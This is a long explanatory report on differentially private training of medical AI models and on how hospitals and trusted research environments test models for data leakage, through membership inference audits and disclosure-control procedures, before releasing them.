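A contract can make the startup pay for misusing the model, but it doesn't remove information about the patients from the weights. The hospital can limit what the weights reveal by training with differential privacy, which caps how much one person's data can change the outcome. Training on more data isn't enough by itself. Antti Honkela, who worked on Tobaben's study of dataset size, says in the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence's news item *How can we ensure anonymity of AI systems?* that developers need techniques like differential privacy for sensitive data.

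### Training with and without one patient

Suppose the hospital ran its training program many times on all its patients, and many times on all but one. Training involves random choices, so each run gives a somewhat different model. Under differential privacy, no kind of model may be much more likely in one case than in the other:

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*) + δ

Here *M* is the training program, *D* and *D*′ are any two datasets that differ in one record, and *S* is any set of models. For example, *S* could be all the models that are at least 97% confident about one patient's scan. If training without that patient produces such a model in 10% of runs and epsilon (ε) is 1, training with the patient can produce one in at most about 27% of runs. The smaller epsilon is, the closer the two percentages must be.

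In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), Abadi, McMahan and colleagues describe delta (δ) as the probability that the plain guarantee breaks, and they prefer a value below one divided by the number of records. Without that limit, the guarantee can be worthless. For example, a program that published each of 1,000 patients' records with probability 1 in 1,000 would meet the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001, yet it would expose one patient on average.

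The definition makes no assumption about the attacker. Because *S* can be any set of models, the limit covers whatever someone might look for in the weights, including by methods not yet invented, and everything the startup later computes from the model. Abadi and colleagues assume an attacker who has the weights, knows exactly how training worked and may even control every record except the one being protected. The guarantee therefore suits weights that the hospital can't take back.

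The guarantee does not stop anyone from learning general facts. If the model shows that smokers often develop a certain tumour, an insurer can apply that to a patient who smokes. But the insurer would have learned the same thing if the hospital had left that patient out of the training data.

### Clipping and noise

DP-SGD, the method Abadi and colleagues developed, limits each record's influence at every step of training. They reject the alternative, in which the hospital trains normally and adds noise to the finished weights, because nobody has a useful limit on how much one record can affect those weights. Noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the model.

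Each step starts with a random selection in which every scan has the same small chance of taking part, say 1%. The program computes a separate gradient for each selected scan. It then clips the gradients, which means that it shrinks any gradient *g* that is longer than a fixed length *C*:

clipped *g* = *g* / max(1, length of *g* / *C*)

In a model with two weights and *C* set to 1, a typical scan might have the gradient (0.3, 0.4), whose length is 0.5, so the program leaves it unchanged. An unusual scan might have the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, so the program shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). Ordinary training often clips gradients too, but usually after averaging them, when one extreme scan may already have dominated the average.

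Next the program sums the clipped gradients and adds random noise to each number in the total. The noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ × *C*. If *C* is 1 and σ is 4, one patient can shift the total by at most 1, which is hard to notice under noise of about 4. But if 1,000 scans each add 0.3 to the total for the first weight, that total shifts by 300 and the noise hardly matters. The program then divides the noisy total by the expected number of scans and updates the weights as usual.

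The model therefore retains patterns that many patients share and mostly loses details that only one patient has. This is the method's purpose, but it also explains much of the loss of accuracy. Feldman argued that models need to memorise some rare cases to recognise others like them, and clipping and noise suppress those cases most.

Every step reveals a little, so the last part of the method keeps a running total. Epsilon grows roughly in proportion to

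*q* × √(*T* × ln(1/δ)) / σ

where *q* is the share of records used in each step and *T* is the number of steps. Doubling the noise halves epsilon, and training for four times as many steps doubles it. In one example from Abadi and colleagues, each step uses 1% of the records, σ is 4 and δ is 0.00001. After 10,000 steps, their accounting method gives an epsilon of about 1.26. The best earlier method gave 9.34 for exactly the same training, so an epsilon can be high simply because the proof behind it is loose.

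### What an attacker can learn at a given epsilon

If delta is small enough to ignore, seeing the model can multiply the odds someone assigns to a patient having been in the data by at most e^ε. If they start at even odds, the probability they assign can therefore rise to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). A membership inference attack's true positive rate is likewise at most e^ε times its false positive rate.

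| Epsilon | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest certainty, starting from 1% | Most members an attack can find at a false positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 88% | 6.9% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 98% | 36% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% | 99.97% |

At an epsilon of 1, an insurer who starts from 1% ends up at 2.7% at most. At 8 the limit on membership inference has all but vanished. (In the last cell, e^ε times 0.1% comes to far more than 100%. The figure comes from the same rule applied in the other direction, to the records an attack does not flag.)

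The LiRA attack identified 10.2% of the members of an ordinary CIFAR-10 model's training set at a false positive rate of 0.1%, a ratio of 102. Under these limits, training with an epsilon below ln(102), or about 4.6, would have prevented that much leakage, but an epsilon of 8 would have allowed it.

### Why real attacks fall short of the limit

An auditor can use the same calculation to test a training program. They make up records, called canaries, include a random half of them in the training data and attack the finished model. If the attack finds 5% of the included canaries and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, the true epsilon must be at least ln(50), or about 3.9, apart from sampling error. Brännvall and colleagues explain that the mathematical guarantee gives an upper limit on leakage and this kind of test gives a lower limit, so the actual leakage is between the two.

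For text models, auditors have to find suitable canaries. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024) audits Gemma 2, a Google text model, fine-tuned on a set of conversations. Many of the model's tokens never occur in those conversations, so they are a simple source of canaries. The results were similar to those for image models.

At a high epsilon, the two limits are usually far apart, because the guarantee covers an attacker who has every other record and sees the noisy gradient from every training step, while the startup gets only the final weights. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) measured how much this extra information matters. Balle's earlier attack, which recovers the one missing training image from the weights, failed at every reasonable privacy setting. An attack that used all the gradients began to work well only at an epsilon between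 100 and 1,000 on handwritten digits, and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10.

They then made the task easier. The attacker has narrowed the missing image down to ten candidates, so a blind guess is right 10% of the time. At an epsilon of 4, the simple limit is 10% × e⁴, which is over 100% and rules out nothing. Hayes and his co-authors calculated a tighter limit directly from the training settings:

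| Chance that a record takes part in each step | Limit on correct guesses | What their best attack achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 20% | about 15% |
| 99% | about 35% | about 32% |

Both rows have the same epsilon and delta, so the hospital should record the noise level, the number of steps and the sampling rate, which together are more informative about reconstruction than epsilon is. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) also shows how a data holder can choose how well the model must resist reconstruction and then calculate the noise needed.

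Tests of text models are mostly reassuring. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google model with one billion parameters, trained from the start with differential privacy at an epsilon of 2. The developers prompted it with the first 50 tokens of about a million passages from its training data. It did not continue any of them with the original text or a close match, while all the earlier Gemma models without this protection reproduced some.

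In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) report more leakage from private fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter text model on six datasets. The table gives the average chance that an attack scored a random training text above a random text from outside the training set, so guessing would give 50%. In each range, the lower figure is for texts unlike the base model's training data, and the higher figure is for texts similar to it.

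| Attack | No privacy | Epsilon 8 | Epsilon 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMIA, with a reference model fine-tuned on similar data | 98–100% | 73–78% | 61–64% |
| A simpler attack that uses only the public base model for comparison | 88–97% | 51–55% | 51% |

The startup has the base model but no similar records, so the second row fits it better. The first row's result for an epsilon of 0.1 is above the maximum that guarantee allows, about 52.5% on this measure, so either the training did not meet the guarantee or the test was flawed. The same fault may have inflated the figures for an epsilon of 8. This weakens the recommendation by Marek and colleagues to use values below 0.1, though their finding that an attacker with similar data does much better than one without it is plausible.

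At an epsilon of 8, then, the hospital's proven guarantee is weak, though its test results look good. Someone may still find a better attack than the ones tested, as Feng and Tramèr did by tampering with base models. Even their attack could not exceed the theoretical limit, so a model with an epsilon of 1 would still have been well protected.

### Whose data the guarantee covers

The definition of differential privacy compares datasets that differ in one record, and a record is not always a person. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri et al., 2026), a large study of chest X-rays, clipped the gradient of each X-ray separately. If a patient has five X-rays in such a dataset, an epsilon of 1 per image becomes as much as 5 for the patient. The hospital can avoid this by treating all of a patient's scans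 as one record and clipping their combined gradient, but it then has fewer records to hide each patient among.

VaultGemma's protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. The developers sampled some documents up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate unit, so in the worst case a document that fits in one sequence has an epsilon of 14 instead of the stated 2. A longer document also has weaker protection than stated because it spans several sequences.

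A person can also appear in someone else's record. A woman's discharge letter may mention her brother's schizophrenia, and so may their mother's. Leaving out the brother's own record would not remove his diagnosis from the data, so the comparison in the definition doesn't capture his risk. The letters that mention him count as a group, and the guarantee for him weakens as the number of letters grows.

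Epsilons add up when the hospital trains several models on the same patients. If it returns separate brain, lung and liver models, each with an epsilon of 2, a patient in all three datasets has a total epsilon of up to 6. Updated versions of a model also add to the total, as do trial runs if the hospital uses their results to choose the final model's settings. Domingo-Ferrer, Sánchez and Blanco-Justicia (2020), in *The Limits of Differential Privacy*, criticise Apple for resetting the total every day when it collected data from its users, since the data still came from the same people.

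When the hospital fine-tunes a base model with differential privacy, this does not protect the people in the base model's training data. Marek and colleagues found that after private fine-tuning, their model still retained most of what the base model had memorised.

The guarantee covers only the people in the data. The startup can still copy a differentially private model, pass it on or distil it, and the owner of the base model can lose as much as it would without differential privacy. A competitor can still learn facts about the collection as a whole, such as the share of scans that came from children. A stolen model may also be harder to trace, because the test based on training order relies on the model memorising the texts used later in training, which differential privacy limits.

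### Who adds the noise

The guarantee depends on the training program doing what the proof assumes. The privacy accounting assumes that each step picks its records independently at random. Abadi and colleagues assumed this in their proof, but for efficiency they shuffled the data and went through it in order. VaultGemma's developers built random picking into the software that feeds data to the model, with a small adjustment to keep the batches the same size. An audit with canaries can expose a mistake, but Brännvall and colleagues warn that a weak audit can miss one.

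NIST, the US standards institute, published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) to help organisations judge claims about differential privacy. Differential privacy limits how much a release adds to what an attacker already knows. NIST's announcement gives the example of a vendor who claims that its software makes re-identification impossible, which differential privacy can't guarantee. To judge the limit it does provide, a hospital needs to know epsilon, delta, the protected unit and how many other releases used the same data.

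If the startup writes the training code, it could leave out the noise and claim to have added it. It could also generate the noise from a secret seed and subtract it later. The hospital therefore has to use its own software to clip the gradients, add the noise and track the privacy loss, and it must release only the weights produced from the noisy gradients.

With this arrangement, the startup can still design the network and the loss function. Clipping and noise limit each patient's influence even if the loss function is malicious, as long as the hospital's software runs it on one record at a time. The same protection covers hidden penalties and the traps in a tampered base model. At a low epsilon, this protection is stronger than DLBox's rules, which do not limit what an honestly trained model memorises. At a high epsilon, a malicious program could get much closer to the guarantee's limit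 on leakage than known attacks on honest training do.

### What it costs in accuracy

VaultGemma shows the cost for a text model trained privately from the start. The table compares its test scores with those of two models trained without privacy, a newer Google model with the same number of parameters and the largest version of GPT-2, which came out in 2019:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
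|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The developers estimated that private training was about five years behind ordinary training. The privately trained model trailed Gemma 3 by the most on TriviaQA, which tests facts that may appear only a few times in the training data.

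The model can make false claims where it failed to learn the facts. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had VaultGemma write articles on science topics and checked the claims against Wikipedia. About 39.5% were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 and 39.1% for GPT-2, which predates the Wikipedia articles. The researchers found that private training spreads a model's predictions over more possible words, which makes wrong words more likely.

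Fine-tuning was less costly, but it also taught the model less. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, on 20,355 Wikipedia articles. They tested it on articles about AI systems that did not exist when GPT-J was first trained:

| Version of GPT-J | Correct claims |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% |
| Fine-tuned at an epsilon of 16 | 33.8% |
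| Fine-tuned at an epsilon of 8 | 31.6% |

In a further test, they trained GPT-2 for 15 passes on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At an epsilon of 13 or below, it did not learn even those that appeared 60 times per pass. Each pass had only about 580 sentences, so the noise was large relative to their contribution, and a bigger dataset should give better results. Still, if a hospital wants a text model to learn about rare drug reactions, private training may prevent that while protecting patients' secrets.

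Medical image classifiers can do much better. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets to train networks that detect five findings, and varied the starting weights. This table gives the average chance, in percent, that the model scores an X-ray with a finding above one without it, so 50 is guessing:

| What the base model learned from | No privacy | Epsilon up to 9 | Epsilon up to 1 |
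|---|---|---|---|
| Other chest X-rays | 87.1 | 83.0 | 82.1 |
| Other chest X-rays, with differential privacy | 84.4 | 77.9 | 77.2 |
| Web photographs, without labels | 85.7 | 75.4 | 73.2 |
| Labelled photographs | 84.6 | 72.6 | 66.8 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 63.9 | 52.9 | 52.1 |

A base model already trained on X-rays needs only small corrections, so clipping and noise do less harm. With such a model, most of the loss had already occurred at an epsilon of 9, and lowering epsilon to 1 reduced the score by less than one further point. A hospital that accepts the loss at 9 therefore has little reason not to choose 1. *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (2026) reports a similar pattern on the same measure. A network pretrained on MIMIC, a hospital dataset, fell from 90.0 without privacy to 85.8 at an epsilon of 8.2 and 83.9 at 0.7. One pretrained on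 ordinary photographs fell from 88.8 to 74.5 at an epsilon of 1.

The setup in the best row of the table gives no protection to the patients whose X-rays trained the base model. Protecting them too, as in the second row, lowers the score by about another five points.

Other medical results vary widely. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies and concluded that models often remain clinically acceptable at an epsilon of about 10 but frequently lose a lot of accuracy near 1. In one study of brain MRI scans, accuracy was 90.1% without differential privacy, 90% at an epsilon of 10 and 81.6% at 1. In a study of skin images, accuracy fell from 69% without differential privacy to 61% at an epsilon of 10 and about 43% at 3. Accuracy fell most on small and varied datasets. Few studies checked whether the loss differed between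 groups of patients, but several of those that did found wider gaps in accuracy between groups.

### Are useful epsilons too large to mean anything?

Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues think differential privacy works for simple statistics but not for machine learning. They note that its inventors recommended an epsilon of at most 1, while usable models need a much higher one. Their example is the CIFAR-10 model from Abadi and colleagues, which was 86% accurate without privacy, 73% at an epsilon of 8 and 67% at 2. They also object to developers using delta to keep epsilon low. Without delta, the same training would have had an epsilon of about 20. The deltas in use were close to one divided by the number of records, which the people who defined differential privacy call very dangerous.

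The accuracy figures are out of date, because that model learned CIFAR-10 with far less help from pretraining than is now usual. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned the last layer of a model pretrained on photographs and reached 89% accuracy at an epsilon of 10, compared with 94% without privacy. At an epsilon of 1 they reached only 62%, which supports the critics, but the X-ray study shows that a suitable base model can make even that epsilon workable.

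The objection to delta applies to the definition but matters less for DP-SGD. A program that publishes a few whole records can satisfy the definition, but DP-SGD never does that. Because its noise follows a bell curve, the same training satisfies many pairs of epsilon and delta, so the hospital can ask for a smaller delta and accept a somewhat higher epsilon. VaultGemma's delta is about one in nine billion.

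The critics have a stronger case about large epsilons. At an epsilon of 8, the proof gives almost no protection against membership inference, so a hospital whose patients all have the same stigmatised disease can't rely on it. The tighter calculation by Hayes and colleagues shows that the same training can still rule out most reconstruction. That may be enough where membership reveals little, as with Foresight, which covers nearly all of England. Otherwise the hospital has to reduce epsilon to about 1 or justify the release with tests of the finished model.

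## How do data holders check a model before it leaves?

If a hospital uses tests to justify releasing a model, someone has to run them, judge the results and be willing to refuse the release. Secure environments have long done this for tables and regressions, but few were ready to do it for trained models.

### Why the usual release review does not fit

Suppose a researcher wants to take a table of patients by age group and diagnosis out of a secure environment. A trained checker who had no part in the analysis looks at how many patients are behind each number. If the facility requires at least ten and one cell contains three, the researcher has to merge that cell with another or leave it blank. The checker also makes sure that nobody can work out the blank cell by subtracting the others from a total. Brännvall and colleagues describe a practitioners' handbook with rules of thumb that checkers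 apply with judgement to tables, graphs and regressions, but it doesn't cover machine learning.

Software can do the routine part of this work. *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022) presents SACRO, a free set of tools that checks tables, plots and regressions before researchers request their release. Its developers want it to assist human checkers, not replace them.

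Unlike a table, a tumour model has no cells for a checker to count. The 2022 recommendations from DARE UK's GRAIMATTER project warn that nobody can tell by looking at a model whether it leaks training data. Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues add that most checkers probably know little about machine learning, so facilities are asking them to assess risks they do not understand.

Even a checker who could measure the leakage would have no agreed limit to compare it with. A table cell with three patients clearly fails a minimum of ten, but no rule settles whether a model may leave if an attack identifies 2% of its training records.

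### From twenty interviews to the first working procedures

Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues report on interviews with 14 secure environments in the UK and 6 elsewhere. None had mature processes or tools for checking AI models. The environments relied partly on manual checks, which the researchers thought were probably inadequate. The underlying study, Kavianpour, Sutherland and colleagues (2022), *Next-Generation Capabilities in Trusted Research Environments*, found that the same facilities handled classical statistics well. It gives the number of interviews as 22, out of 73 operators contacted. Because most operators declined, the interviews can't show how common the gap in checking AI models was.

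Some facilities have since written procedures. As part of DARE UK's *VISTA* project, the secure environment for the East of England tested the SACRO tools and wrote instructions for researchers and for the staff who run the airlock. It reports that it safely exported "outputs from AI and machine learning models", which could mean predictions and accuracy figures as well as the models themselves. The instructions for researchers, which Eastern England SDE (2026) published in March, explain how to assess a model's privacy risks before it can leave.

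Other facilities still keep models inside. As of December 2025, UK LLC, which holds data from long-running population studies, let researchers bring AI models in but not take any out. *Enabling AI Research within a Trusted Research Environment* (Hotchkiss, Squires and Thompson, 2025) combines a risk assessment with secure hosting, so that people can use a model without receiving a copy.

### Before training starts

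Suppose the startup's developers work inside the hospital's secure environment and want to leave with a tumour model trained on scans of 10,000 patients. DARE UK recommends that the developers discuss the disclosure risk with the hospital when they apply. If nobody raises it until the model is finished, the only remedies are to retrain the model or restrict its release.

At this stage the facility can rule out models that store their training records. *Practical guide to Artificial Intelligence risks and mitigations for Trusted Research Environments* (2025) sorts models into a few groups by their type of output, and each group has its own checks. If a model stores records, the developers either anonymise the data first or offer the model only through controlled queries. For other groups, the facility has to estimate the risk by simulating attacks.

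That guide is part of RELEASE-AI, a framework described in *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026). The framework divides a project into six phases: design, governance, development, evaluation, disclosure control and release. Each of its 28 statements is assigned to a role, such as the researcher or the facility's operator, and marked as something that person must, should or could do. The framework also places projects in tiers by how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak would do, so a model trained on data from HIV patients would presumably get stricter checks than one trained on knee X-rays. The paper's abstract reports no results from using the framework.

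Next, the facility sets aside some data, which DARE UK recommends the research team never receive. Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues suggest setting aside 10%, which here would be 1,000 of the 10,000 patients. Checkers can use these patients' scans to confirm the model's accuracy independently, and they also need the scans as the comparison group for membership inference tests.

The facility should choose the held-back patients at random before training, because differences in date or source between the groups would spoil the comparison, as they did in many published tests of language models. It should also hold back every record from those patients. If one of a patient's scans is in the training data and another is in the comparison group, the model may respond to both as it does to training data.

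### Warnings while the developers work

*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) presents SACRO-ML, a companion to SACRO for trained models. Its SafeModel component adds checks to common model types, including decision trees, random forests, support vector machines and neural networks. Developers use these versions much like the ordinary ones.

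The facility writes its limits into a file that developers can read but not change. For example, it can require at least five patients in each leaf of a decision tree. The usual default is one, so a developer who leaves it unchanged can produce a tree with a leaf for a single patient. SafeModel warns about such choices before training, when developers can still change them without having to retrain. It uses differentially private training where a suitable method is available. It also detects when someone changes a setting after training without retraining the model, which would make a risky model look safely trained.

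These warnings can identify unsafe settings, but a setting that triggers no warning isn't necessarily safe. Brännvall and colleagues quote GRAIMATTER's finding that many settings "appear safe for one dataset, but highly unsafe for others". So the facility still has to test the finished model.

### Simulated attacks

SACRO-ML includes the LiRA attack, which Smith and colleagues chose because it can show whether even a few people are identifiable. Checkers look for the same risk when they examine each cell of a table.

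A model that withstands LiRA could still be vulnerable to a better attack after it leaves. SACRO-ML therefore also includes a worst-case test, which trains an attack on the model's own outputs for records labelled as training or held-back data and measures how well the attack separates the two groups. No outsider would have these labelled outputs, so a real attacker would have to guess how the model behaves on its training data. Brännvall and colleagues suggest comparing the two tests. If the worst-case attack does far better than LiRA, a better-informed attacker might also do better, though the worst-case figure can overstate what any real attacker could achieve.

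Another test covers an attacker who knows everything about a patient except one detail, such as whether they smoke. The test tries every possible value and notes which one makes the model most confident. If no value stands out, it records "don't know". A useful model can often fill in the detail correctly for people it has never seen, because smoking is related to other things in the record. SACRO-ML therefore compares the two groups:

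attribute risk ratio = share of training patients guessed correctly / share of held-back patients guessed correctly

If the attack guesses correctly for 12% of the training patients and 8% of the held-back patients, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio above 1 suggests that the model reveals more about the patients it was trained on than general patterns would. For a number such as age, a guess counts as correct if it is within 10% of the true value. The facility and the developers then discuss which details are sensitive enough to matter.

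The paper describes how the tools work but does not measure how many leaky models they catch. The attacks in the version it describes do not test whether a text model repeats passages from patients' letters, or look for records that malicious training code has hidden in the weights. A hospital that lets the startup run its own code needs protection against such hiding before training starts.

### The decision and the record

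Someone other than the developers should decide whether the model can leave, and should set the pass mark before seeing the results. Suppose the hospital will accept a model if the attack identifies no more than 0.5% of the training patients beyond those it would flag by chance. The test gives an estimate of 0.3%, but the true figure could plausibly be as high as 0.6%. Brännvall and colleagues describe a rule, borrowed from measurement science, that compares the upper figure of 0.6% with the limit, so this model would fail. A less strict version, from banking supervision, has a middle zone in which the reviewer asks for more evidence.

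If the model fails, the developers can retrain it with stronger protection, or the hospital can offer query access instead. The report should include every attempt, because a team that retrains and retests ten times may pass by luck, and a reader who sees only the last result would not know.

DARE UK recommends storing a snapshot of the software that produced the released model, so that an auditor can reproduce it. The test report matters even more if the hospital later deletes the training data, because nobody can then repeat the test. The report should describe the attacker the test assumed and list the events that would require a new assessment. It should give results for the most exposed patients as well as the average, because an average over 9,000 people will hardly help a patient who asks about their own risk a year later.

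### What actual facilities require

The rules vary more than the shared recommendations would suggest.

| Facility | What it asks for | Attack testing | What may leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findata, Finland's authority for reusing health and social data | A form with 28 questions | The form asks whether anyone has tested the model | Decided case by case |
| HIC, Dundee | A triage form, model statistics and project documents | Its own experts attack the model | Decided case by case |
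| Vivli, a platform for sharing clinical trial data | A permitted type of model | None in its baseline rules | Traditional models, but no deep learning or generative AI |
| UK LLC | Not applicable | Not applicable | No AI models at present |

Brännvall and colleagues describe Findata's form, dated April 2025, on which applicants describe the model, its training data, performance and intended use, and any privacy techniques. Findata then checks anonymity through a risk-based assessment. This process takes little effort and makes applicants think about the right subjects. But applicants want the model released and supply the evidence themselves, so they could make the model look safe by leaving things out.

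The Health Informatics Centre (HIC) at the University of Dundee tests models itself. According to HIC's *Disclosure control of AI/ML models*, an expert with full access to the weights runs several attacks, including worst-case ones, and writes a report with numerical risk scores. HIC also checks that the developers understand the risks and that any third party has signed the necessary agreements. It keeps the documents and correspondence as an audit trail and reserves the right to refuse a release.

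HIC also asks for the size of the model file. GRAIMATTER's rule of thumb is that the file should be orders of magnitude smaller than the training data, which helps to catch models that store their training records. The rule reveals little about neural networks. Five thousand MRI scans of 13 megabytes each take up 65 gigabytes, so an 80-megabyte tumour model trained on them would pass easily, even though malicious code could hide many compressed scans in it. A text model with a billion weights takes up at least two gigabytes, so if the hospital fine-tuned it on 10,000 letters totalling 20 megabytes, it would fail by a wide margin, however little it had memorised.

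### Does Vivli's line follow the risk?

Vivli's *AI/ML Model Requirements* (2025) permit the export of random forests, support vector regression, nearest-neighbour models and other traditional types, but prohibit deep learning and generative models. Vivli reviews a model only if it meets these requirements.

Vivli's rule on which models may be released would be badly suited to identifiable hospital records. It permits nearest-neighbour models and others that store training records, which GRAIMATTER regards as generally unsuitable for release, but prohibits networks that may reveal little about most patients.

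Vivli's rules make more sense if its trial data are already anonymous. Copies of the records in an exported model would then do patients much less harm, though the trial's sponsor might still object to someone taking the data out of the platform. But anonymity also weakens the case against deep networks. Brännvall and colleagues point out that a model can't contain more information about individuals than the data it was trained on. If the records are anonymous even to someone who can see all of them, a network trained only on those records should be safe to give to that person. The records may not be anonymous to a recipient who knows more than the people inside the platform did, but then the nearest-neighbour model isn't safe either.

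The line fits better with what a reviewer can inspect. A reviewer can open a nearest-neighbour model and see which records it contains, whereas a large network could contain hidden data or material from earlier training elsewhere. That concern is sensible for a platform that does not test models, but a facility with identifiable data should not copy the list.

### Controls in a commercial clean room

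AWS Clean Rooms ML relies more on limits the partners set in advance, such as who may receive the model and how large the exported file may be.

The data holder can also have the service add noise to the metrics that the training code reports. Without noise, the startup could write code that reports the model's error on one patient to many decimal places and call it a measure of progress. Noise hides small differences in the reported figures, although code that reports enough figures might still get information out.

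Another option is to train the model on synthetic data, which a generator produces to resemble the real records. Developers then never train directly on a patient's record. But the generator is itself trained on the real records and can memorise them like any other model, so DARE UK recommends treating synthetic data as personal data.

These controls suit companies that cannot examine every model, but they do not show how much a particular model reveals about a particular patient.

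### How much a test could have missed

If the hospital attacks its model and finds nothing unusual, the model may be safe or the test may have been too weak. Brännvall and colleagues argue that a privacy test should be reported with the same information as a laboratory measurement, starting with its detection limit, the smallest leakage it would reliably detect.

For example, a hospital might run a test that wrongly flags one record in a thousand on 1,000 training records. Even if the model leaks nothing, the test will flag one record on average. It will flag three or more in 8% of runs, and four or more in 1.9%. If the hospital wants less than a 5% risk of a false alarm, it needs at least four flags before it can treat the result as evidence of a leak.

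The next question is how many patients have to be exposed before the test will probably reach four. The answer depends on how many of the exposed patients the attack can find. This table assumes that the hospital wants a 95% chance of detecting the leak:

| Share of exposed patients the attack finds | Exposed patients per 1,000 needed for reliable detection |
|---|---|
| All | about 7 |
| Half | about 14 |
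| One in ten | about 68 |

A model that exposes five patients in a thousand could therefore easily pass. (The table treats the number of exposed patients in the sample as partly random. If exactly four were exposed and the attack found every one, four flags would be certain.)

A larger test can detect a leak that affects a smaller share of patients, but it can also miss more exposed people. With 100,000 training records and the same false positive rate, the smallest detectable leak falls from 0.67% of patients to 0.036%. That is still 36 people, more than in the smaller test, because the number of false alarms grows with the sample and hides them.

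The example also assumes the hospital knows the false positive rate exactly. If it has to estimate the rate from 1,000 held-back patients and one of them is flagged, it needs seven flags among the training patients instead of four. The detection limit then rises to about 12 exposed patients per 1,000, even for an attack that finds them all.

After the test, the hospital can calculate how much leakage could remain. If the test flags one record, up to 0.37% of the patients could be exposed, at the usual 95% confidence level. This figure assumes that the attack finds every exposed patient, and no such calculation covers a stronger attack.

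The hospital can plant made-up records (canaries) in the training data to estimate what share of records the attack finds. If the attack misses most of the canaries, its failure to find real patients is weak evidence that their records are safe. If it finds them, the hospital still has to assume that the patients most at risk resemble the canaries before relying on the result.

### Tests that read too low or too high

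A test can also be biased, meaning its results are systematically too low or too high. For example, using too few reference models can make a leaky model look safe. In one of Brännvall's experiments, an attack with 64 reference models found 12.9% of the training records at a false positive rate of 1%. With 8, it found 9.2% or 2.7%, depending on how the tester estimated the spread of the scores. A hospital that used the weakest version would have missed about four fifths of the records the strongest found.

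Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, describe two common mistakes that have the opposite effect, making leakage look worse than it is. The first is in how testers train reference models. They usually draw every training set from the same pool, often using half of it each time, so the sets overlap and the models resemble each other more than models trained on fresh data would. LiRA compares the effect of one record with the ordinary variation between models, so if that variation is too small, the record seems to stand out more than it does.

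If each training set uses *N* of the *N*₊ records in the pool, the measured variance is too small by roughly the factor

*f* = 1 − *N* / *N*₊

When each set uses half the pool, *f* is 0.5, and the effect of a record appears to be 1/√0.5, or about 1.4, times its true size. Suppose 69% of the time, a model trained on a patient's scan would actually give the scan a higher score than a model trained without it. The uncorrected test would report about 76%.

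Testers can correct this by rescaling the scores, which takes no extra computation. The correction worked well for image models fine-tuned on Patch Camelyon, the tissue images from the earlier section on membership inference. On a table of census records, it tended to overcorrect when the training sets used a large part of the pool, because some of the variation between models comes from the randomness of training and not from the choice of records. A version that takes more computation separates these two sources of variation by training models on different fractions of the pool.

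The second mistake is to use a single cut-off for everyone. Suppose an attack never wrongly flags 900 of 1,000 patients but wrongly flags each of the other 100 in 1% of runs. Its average false positive rate is 0.1%, as the tester intended, but a flag on one of those 100 patients is much less reliable than this average suggests. In the experiments by Jälkö and colleagues, pooling the scores overstated the average risk. They correct this by first comparing each patient's score with the scores from models trained without that patient. With 64 reference models, this came close to a careful calculation with 4,096.

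Overestimating leakage is safer for patients than underestimating it, but it can lead a hospital to reject a good model or add noise that makes the model miss tumours. It also makes comparisons unreliable, since one training method may look safer than another only because the test overestimates its leakage by less.

Neither correction solves the problem that an average can hide the most exposed records. Jälkö and colleagues cite an experiment by Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr in which an attack found 4% of the records on average at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but found the most exposed record 99.9% of the time. A hospital that reported only the 4% would have hidden the fact that one person's membership in the training data was practically certain to be detected. Finding that person reliably takes many more reference models, which is why testers often settle for the average.

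### Cheaper warning signs

Because reference models can take so much computation, facilities look for signs that a model is risky before they pay for a full attack.

Preen and Smith check decision trees and related models in stages. They check the settings before training, then examine the structure of the trained trees, for instance how few patients share a leaf. They run the attacks, which take a lot of computing, only on models that pass both checks. The approach works because settings that are riskier than others on one dataset tend to be riskier on other datasets too. The amount of risk still depends on the data, which explains why GRAIMATTER found settings that were safe on one dataset and unsafe on another.

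For a neural network, the easiest sign of leakage to check is the difference in accuracy between training data and new data. Suppose the tumour model correctly classifies 99% of its training scans and 93% of new ones. An attacker who guesses that every correctly classified scan was in the training data will flag 99% of the training scans and 93% of the new ones. These rates differ by the same six points as the accuracies, so a large accuracy gap always means that the model leaks some information about which data it was trained on.

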